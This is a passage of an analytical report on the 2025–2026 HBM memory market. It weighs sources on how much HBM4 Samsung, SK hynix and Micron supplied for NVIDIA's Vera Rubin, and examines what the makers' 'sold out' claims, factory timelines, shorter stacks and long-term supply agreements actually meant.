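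At $560 to $700 a stack, Samsung's $1 billion in HBM4 revenue equals about 1.4 to 1.8 million stacks, enough for roughly 2,500 to 3,100 Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA would need far fewer for evaluation; SK hynix's samples, by comparison, numbered in the tens of thousands. If Dealsite was right, nearly all of Samsung's HBM4 must have gone to other customers, most likely AMD. If most of it went to NVIDIA, either Dealsite was wrong or its sources were calling commercial quantities "paid samples."

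A company's statement to investors deserves more weight than an unnamed source, but the two accounts may be about different things. Samsung could truthfully say it was selling mass-produced HBM4 for Vera Rubin even if NVIDIA was still buying it in batches for testing and had not placed a volume order. Samsung was most likely selling mass-produced stacks to NVIDIA in the first half of 2026, but fewer than the January reports had led people to expect.

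In the summer, Samsung projected that its HBM4 sales would triple in the third quarter, according to S&P Global. On 29 October, it told analysts that they had more than tripled and reached 60% of its HBM revenue (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Samsung also said it had already met its goal for the second half of the year, which was to have as large a share of HBM as of DRAM overall.

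The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in total HBM revenue in the third quarter. SK hynix didn't expect HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue until the fourth quarter, which suggests that HBM4 made up less than half of its HBM revenue in the third. If Bernstein's estimate and SK hynix's forecast are both correct, Samsung's HBM4 revenue was at least 20% higher than SK hynix's.

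This is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with SK hynix supplying two-thirds of NVIDIA's HBM4. If SK hynix's HBM revenue in the quarter is set at 100, and 50 of that was HBM4, all sold to NVIDIA, Samsung's HBM4 revenue would be at least 60. If both charged the same price, SK hynix could have two-thirds of NVIDIA's purchases only if Samsung sold NVIDIA no more than 25 and sold the rest, about 60% of its HBM4, to other customers.

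AMD and others were buying HBM4, so that may have happened. This is also only one quarter, and SK hynix expected to sell much more HBM4 in the next one. Still, SK hynix's share of actual deliveries in the third quarter was probably below the two-thirds of orders that Yonhap's sources had expected it to get.

### Micron: was it left out?

In December 2025 Micron seemed likely to take third place among NVIDIA's HBM4 suppliers. TrendForce cited a SeDaily report that Micron had met NVIDIA's HBM4 specifications and delivered its final customer samples. Micron told investors on 17 December that it had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply, including HBM4, and that it would increase HBM4 production in the second quarter of 2026.

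Reports then spread that Micron had failed to win HBM4 business from NVIDIA. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy rejected them in February 2026, saying that Micron was already producing HBM4 in high volume and had begun shipping it to customers, a quarter ahead of schedule. In March, the press again reported that NVIDIA had left Micron out of Vera Rubin. That month, Micron announced volume production of a 36 GB, 12-high HBM4 stack "designed for NVIDIA Vera Rubin".

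Micron's statements make it very unlikely that its HBM4 had failed altogether, because it would hardly mass-produce a product that nobody had agreed to buy. They do not show how much NVIDIA bought, since "designed for" only describes what the product is suited to, and Micron did not publish an order or its share of NVIDIA's orders. The March reports would still be roughly right if NVIDIA had given Micron only a small allocation, or had left it out of the first orders and planned to add it later.

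If SK hynix had 60% to 70% of NVIDIA's orders, as estimated, Samsung could have had all of the other 30% to 40% or shared it with Micron. The lower speed requirement in October should have made it easier for Micron to qualify more of its output.

### Vera Rubin at the end of 2026

On 17 November 2026, reports circulated in Korea that mass shipments of Vera Rubin would slip to the first half of 2027. According to Lee (2026), in *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*, people in the industry gave two explanations: a shortage of HBM and a poor yield of substrates, the boards on which chip packages sit.

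NVIDIA's own statements soon suggested the opposite. *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수* (Kwon, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, with its August to October results, published the same day in the United States, said it was expanding production of the 72-GPU racks and had begun supplying customers. Two weeks later Buck gave the figure of more than 1,000 racks a month and called it the fastest production increase of any NVIDIA product. The first production rack had taken only a month to reach a customer.

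A thousand racks a month is 72,000 GPUs, which most people would call mass shipment. So the report of a delay was wrong if it meant that NVIDIA would ship only small numbers in 2026. It could still be right if NVIDIA had planned to ship several thousand racks a month by then and had to postpone part of that increase. NVIDIA has not published its original monthly targets.

Memory alone probably did not limit NVIDIA to 1,000 racks a month. At that rate, Vera Rubin uses about 1.7 million stacks a quarter. If only half of Samsung's first $1 billion in HBM4 revenue came in the second quarter, its third-quarter HBM4 revenue was above $1.5 billion. Even at $700 a stack, that would be more than 2.1 million stacks, so Samsung alone would have been making more HBM4 than those racks needed.

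Some of Samsung's stacks went to other customers, and some may have been too slow for NVIDIA's original target, so a shortage of *qualified* memory is still possible. A shortage would help explain why NVIDIA relaxed the speed requirement three weeks before the delay report. A substrate problem would explain a delay even if memory was plentiful, but neither NVIDIA nor the memory makers have confirmed one.

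In its November results, NVIDIA acknowledged that memory was putting pressure on its costs. It forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, and rising memory prices were squeezing its profitability despite record revenue, according to Lee (2026) in *"엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*.

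## What "sold out" meant

When SK hynix said its 2026 output was sold out, it meant that customers had committed to buying roughly everything it planned to make. Most of that memory had not been made yet, and part of it would come from a factory that was still installing its first equipment. Some headlines misreported these commitments as completed sales, and even as sales to NVIDIA alone.

### The claim and the headlines

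On the 29 October 2025 call, chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said that SK hynix had secured customer demand for all its DRAM and flash products, including HBM, through 2026. Another executive said that capacity for all of them had "essentially been sold out", according to Alpha Spread's transcript. HBM had been selling out since 2023, and the company expected supply to stay tight into 2027. The sell-out of ordinary DRAM and flash storage was new.

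Headlines soon dropped the qualifier "virtually". The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* quotes the company as saying "virtually sold out". The rest of the headline of Notebookcheck's *SK hynix sells out its DRAM, NAND, and HBM chip supply* names NVIDIA as the buyer, but the article says only that "much of it" went to NVIDIA.

SK hynix's accounts show that it had more than one buyer. Its largest customer, presumably NVIDIA, provided 23.9% of revenue in 2025, according to SK hynix's share filing. In the first quarter of 2026, the two largest customers provided 14.8% and 12.4%. DIGITIMES also reported a second customer above 10% for the first half of the year (Wang, 2026, *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five*).

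SK hynix's largest customer spent more in the first quarter even though its share of revenue fell, because total revenue grew so fast. Its 14.8% share came to about 7.8 trillion won, a third more than it spent in an average quarter of 2025. NVIDIA may still have bought most of the HBM. If NVIDIA was the largest customer and bought only HBM, it spent about 23 trillion won in 2025, or roughly three-quarters of the 30 trillion won that Deep News estimated for SK hynix's HBM sales.

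"Sold out" also revealed little about how firm each sale was. SK hynix said that some customers had issued purchase orders for 2026 in advance, which implies that others had not. NVIDIA had yet to finish testing HBM4. But the claim did describe scarcity accurately. In July 2026, SK hynix told prospective shareholders that demand had exceeded its supply in recent quarters and that its factories were running at full capacity around the clock.

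### Samsung and Micron sold out too

Samsung made nearly the same claim a day after SK hynix. It had secured customers for all the HBM it planned to make in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics*, but it could still enlarge that plan. ARY News' *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output* reports that the plan was already a significant expansion on 2025 and that Samsung was considering a further increase because requests kept coming in.

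The "sold out" statement covered every generation of HBM and every customer, so it could be true even though Samsung's HBM4 had not yet passed NVIDIA's final tests.

Like SK hynix and Samsung, Micron sold its 2026 supply ahead of production. It was slower to sell out, but it described its commitments more firmly than SK hynix, which had spoken of completed discussions, or Samsung, which had spoken of secured demand. In September 2025, Micron had mostly settled prices for HBM3E, was still discussing HBM4, and expected to sell the rest of its 2026 supply within months, according to The Star's *Micron forecasts first-quarter revenue above estimates on AI demand* (2025). Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) state that by 17 December it had "completed agreements on price and volume" for all of that year's supply.

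From mid-December, a company that needed more HBM for 2026 could get it only by persuading one of the three suppliers to expand production or divert memory from another customer.

### Why supply could not catch up

A wafer yields only about a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so an existing factory makes about three fewer bits of ordinary DRAM for every extra bit of HBM. Micron expects this ratio to get worse with each generation.

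HBM made up about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments in 2025 and more than half of its operating profit, according to estimates in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). If the 20% refers to bits, and HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, then HBM took up about 43% of the company's DRAM wafers. SK hynix could not make much more HBM without making noticeably less ordinary DRAM, which its customers were also short of.

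The alternative is to build factories, which takes years. The slowest part is often the cleanroom, the dust-free space where the chips are made. The table combines SK hynix's dates with the plans Micron gave in December 2025.

| Factory | Start | First cleanroom or output | Full capacity or later phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Investment decision, end of 2023 | Cleanroom October 2025, first wafers early 2026 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
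| SK hynix fab 1, Yongin | Construction, February 2025 | Cleanroom early 2027 | Remaining phases by end of 2030 |
| Micron's second Idaho fab | Construction, 2026 | In operation by end of 2028 | |
| Micron's first New York fab | Construction, early 2026 | Supply from 2030 | |

M15X was the only one of these that could help in 2026, and SK hynix had chosen to build it almost two years before its customers' talks ended. Spending more could not add capacity much sooner. SK hynix worked to bring Yongin forward, but its first cleanroom moved only from about May 2027 to the first quarter of that year. When demand is high, key equipment can take more than a year to arrive after a cleanroom is ready.

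In June 2026, indirect buyers of ordinary DRAM sued SK hynix and two other memory makers in California, alleging that they had conspired since about October 2022 to restrict supply and raise prices, partly by moving capacity to HBM. The case is at an early stage, and SK hynix says it will defend itself. Wafer ratios and construction times can explain a shortage without a conspiracy, but they do not rule one out.

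Forecasts also differ on how long the shortage will last. SK hynix expects it to continue through 2030 (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* thinks the first Yongin fab will add about 60% to SK hynix's capacity by 2030 and, together with rivals' expansions, will weaken the memory makers' pricing power. Spread over four years, 60% is about 12% a year, while SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027 alone (Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The gap is smaller than those two numbers suggest, because newer processes will also get more bits out of each wafer. Still, SK hynix's forecast looks more plausible for 2027 than for 2030.

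### Whether SK hynix kept its capacity in HBM

On the October 2025 call, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether SK hynix would move capacity back to ordinary DRAM if it became more profitable than HBM. An executive answered that the company would not immediately change its mix in response to a shift in margins that might be short-lived. HBM customers needed agreed long-term volumes and uninterrupted supply, and SK hynix also considered its relationships with them and their potential for growth.

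Ordinary DRAM did become more profitable, and stayed so for most of 2026. In October 2026 Dealsite reported that SK hynix was postponing some HBM4 equipment. According to Zhang's summary, people in the equipment industry said some orders for back-end machines had slipped from the second half of 2026 into 2027. SK hynix had not told some suppliers its investment plans for the next year. One source said the company had been conservative about HBM in the second half and had moved some investment to ordinary DRAM. SK hynix would also give priority to ordinary DRAM in the first cleanroom at Yongin.

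The reports do not clearly show that SK hynix made the shift it had said it would not make. They concern new investment, whereas the executive had been talking about existing capacity. SK hynix had also already placed most of its HBM4 equipment orders for the year. The Yongin line is expected to use the 1c process, but SK hynix makes the DRAM in its HBM4 with the older 1b process, so that line would not have made HBM4 chips without a redesign.

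The postponed orders do not prove a production problem either, as Dealsite's sources cautioned. Later that month, SK hynix said it was raising M15X to full capacity by the end of the year to supply more HBM4 (Park). It most likely kept the HBM capacity it had promised customers and became more selective about adding to it. Ordinary DRAM had earned better margins for three quarters, so this would be consistent with the company's answer in 2025, which had ruled out only a quick reaction.

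### Shorter stacks

Customers who cannot get more memory can put less of it in each product. In August 2026, NVIDIA reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to make more of their Vera Rubin HBM4 in 8-high rather than 12-high stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*).

A Rubin GPU with eight 12-high stacks uses 96 DRAM chips. With 8-high stacks it would use 64, so the DRAM for ten GPUs would be enough for fifteen. Each GPU would have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB, but it could keep its full bandwidth because it would still have eight stacks. The saving applies only to DRAM, since fifteen GPUs would need 120 base dies instead of the 80 needed for ten, and the 40 extra stacks would also need packaging.

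The change came too late to help in 2026. Samsung and SK hynix aim to start volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to NVIDIA in the second quarter of 2027, according to a ZDNet Korea report cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

NVIDIA is considering a bigger reduction for Rubin Ultra, which is due in the second half of 2027. It had advertised up to 1 terabyte of HBM4E per GPU. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (Kwon, 2026), citing The Information, reports that NVIDIA tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory in the summer of 2026. Some had only 192 or 256 GB, less than the current Rubin has. If these versions use eight stacks, 192 GB corresponds to 8-high HBM4, and 256 GB to 8-high HBM4E with 4 GB chips instead of 3 GB ones. NVIDIA had not settled the final specification.

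SK hynix presented the move to shorter stacks as proof of how scarce HBM is. It told analysts in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and that they wanted the same total memory divided into more stacks so they could build more AI systems (Dong). It had already allowed for a switch from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E in its supply plans (Kwon and Park).

Scarcity is probably the main reason, but NVIDIA was also concerned about heat and packaging yields, and 12-high HBM4E was still technically uncertain. The "more than twice" figure may overstate demand, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. In October 2025 SK hynix said that OpenAI's request alone was more than twice the world's HBM production capacity. In its share filing, the company warns that customers may order early for fear of shortages and later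 cancel, so real demand could be lower than orders suggest.

### From annual deals to longer commitments

Scarcity also made customers want to secure supply further ahead. In 2026 SK hynix announced two arrangements with NVIDIA and a series of long-term agreements with other, mostly unnamed customers. They differ greatly in how much they oblige anyone to buy or deliver:

| Arrangement | Published terms on volume |
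|---|---|
| NVIDIA and SK hynix technology partnership, June 2026 | None |
| SK Group and NVIDIA letters of intent, July 2026 | None for memory |
| SK hynix's long-term agreements with 14 customers, by October 2026 | More than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, secured partly by deposits |
| Micron's agreements with 16 customers, by June 2026 | Binding volumes, with payment due even if the customer does not take delivery |

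The June partnership is mainly about developing memory together and using NVIDIA's software to design chips and run factories. NVIDIA (2026) says in its announcement that the multiyear agreement "supports supply", but gives no more detail on quantity or price than SK hynix's share filing does.

In July, SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, and NVIDIA (2026) described plans worth more than $500 billion. That sum also covers data centres, including one of up to 2 gigawatts that SK Telecom intends to build with Vera Rubin systems containing SK hynix's HBM4. The companies did not say how much of it was for memory. SK hynix's partnership is supposed to give NVIDIA a stable supply of future memory, but the two sides signed letters of intent. In its legal notice, SK hynix tells readers not to rely on the release in connection with "any contract, commitment, or investment decision".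 Nothing the two companies announced in June or July obliges NVIDIA to buy any memory, though they may have firmer terms in private.

The long-term agreements are more substantial. They normally run for five years, and some customers are already discussing extensions, according to *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (Kwon, 2026). Prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and deposits encourage customers to turn their purchase plans into orders. SK hynix said that the 14 customers with these agreements include large cloud companies, but Kwon does not name them, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA is one.

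In October 2026, SK hynix used "sold out" even more broadly than in 2025. It said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029, but it was counting demand still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. Signed agreements covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix considered the remaining demand very likely to materialise because it was based on customers' specific purchase plans, though customers could still change those plans if AI investment slowed.

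Micron has published more about its terms than SK hynix has. Its contracts set a minimum and a maximum price, and customers have backed them with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, according to Fortune (2026). The contracts cover only about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume through 2030, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. SK hynix has committed a larger share of its output, at least for the next two years. But outsiders don't know the size of its customers' deposits or the penalties for withdrawing, so they cannot tell whether its agreements are as hard to leave.

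Long-term agreements also have not replaced the yearly HBM negotiations. SK hynix still held annual talks on HBM prices and volumes for 2027. A customer with a five-year agreement may have secured priority for supply but still have to negotiate volume and price each year.
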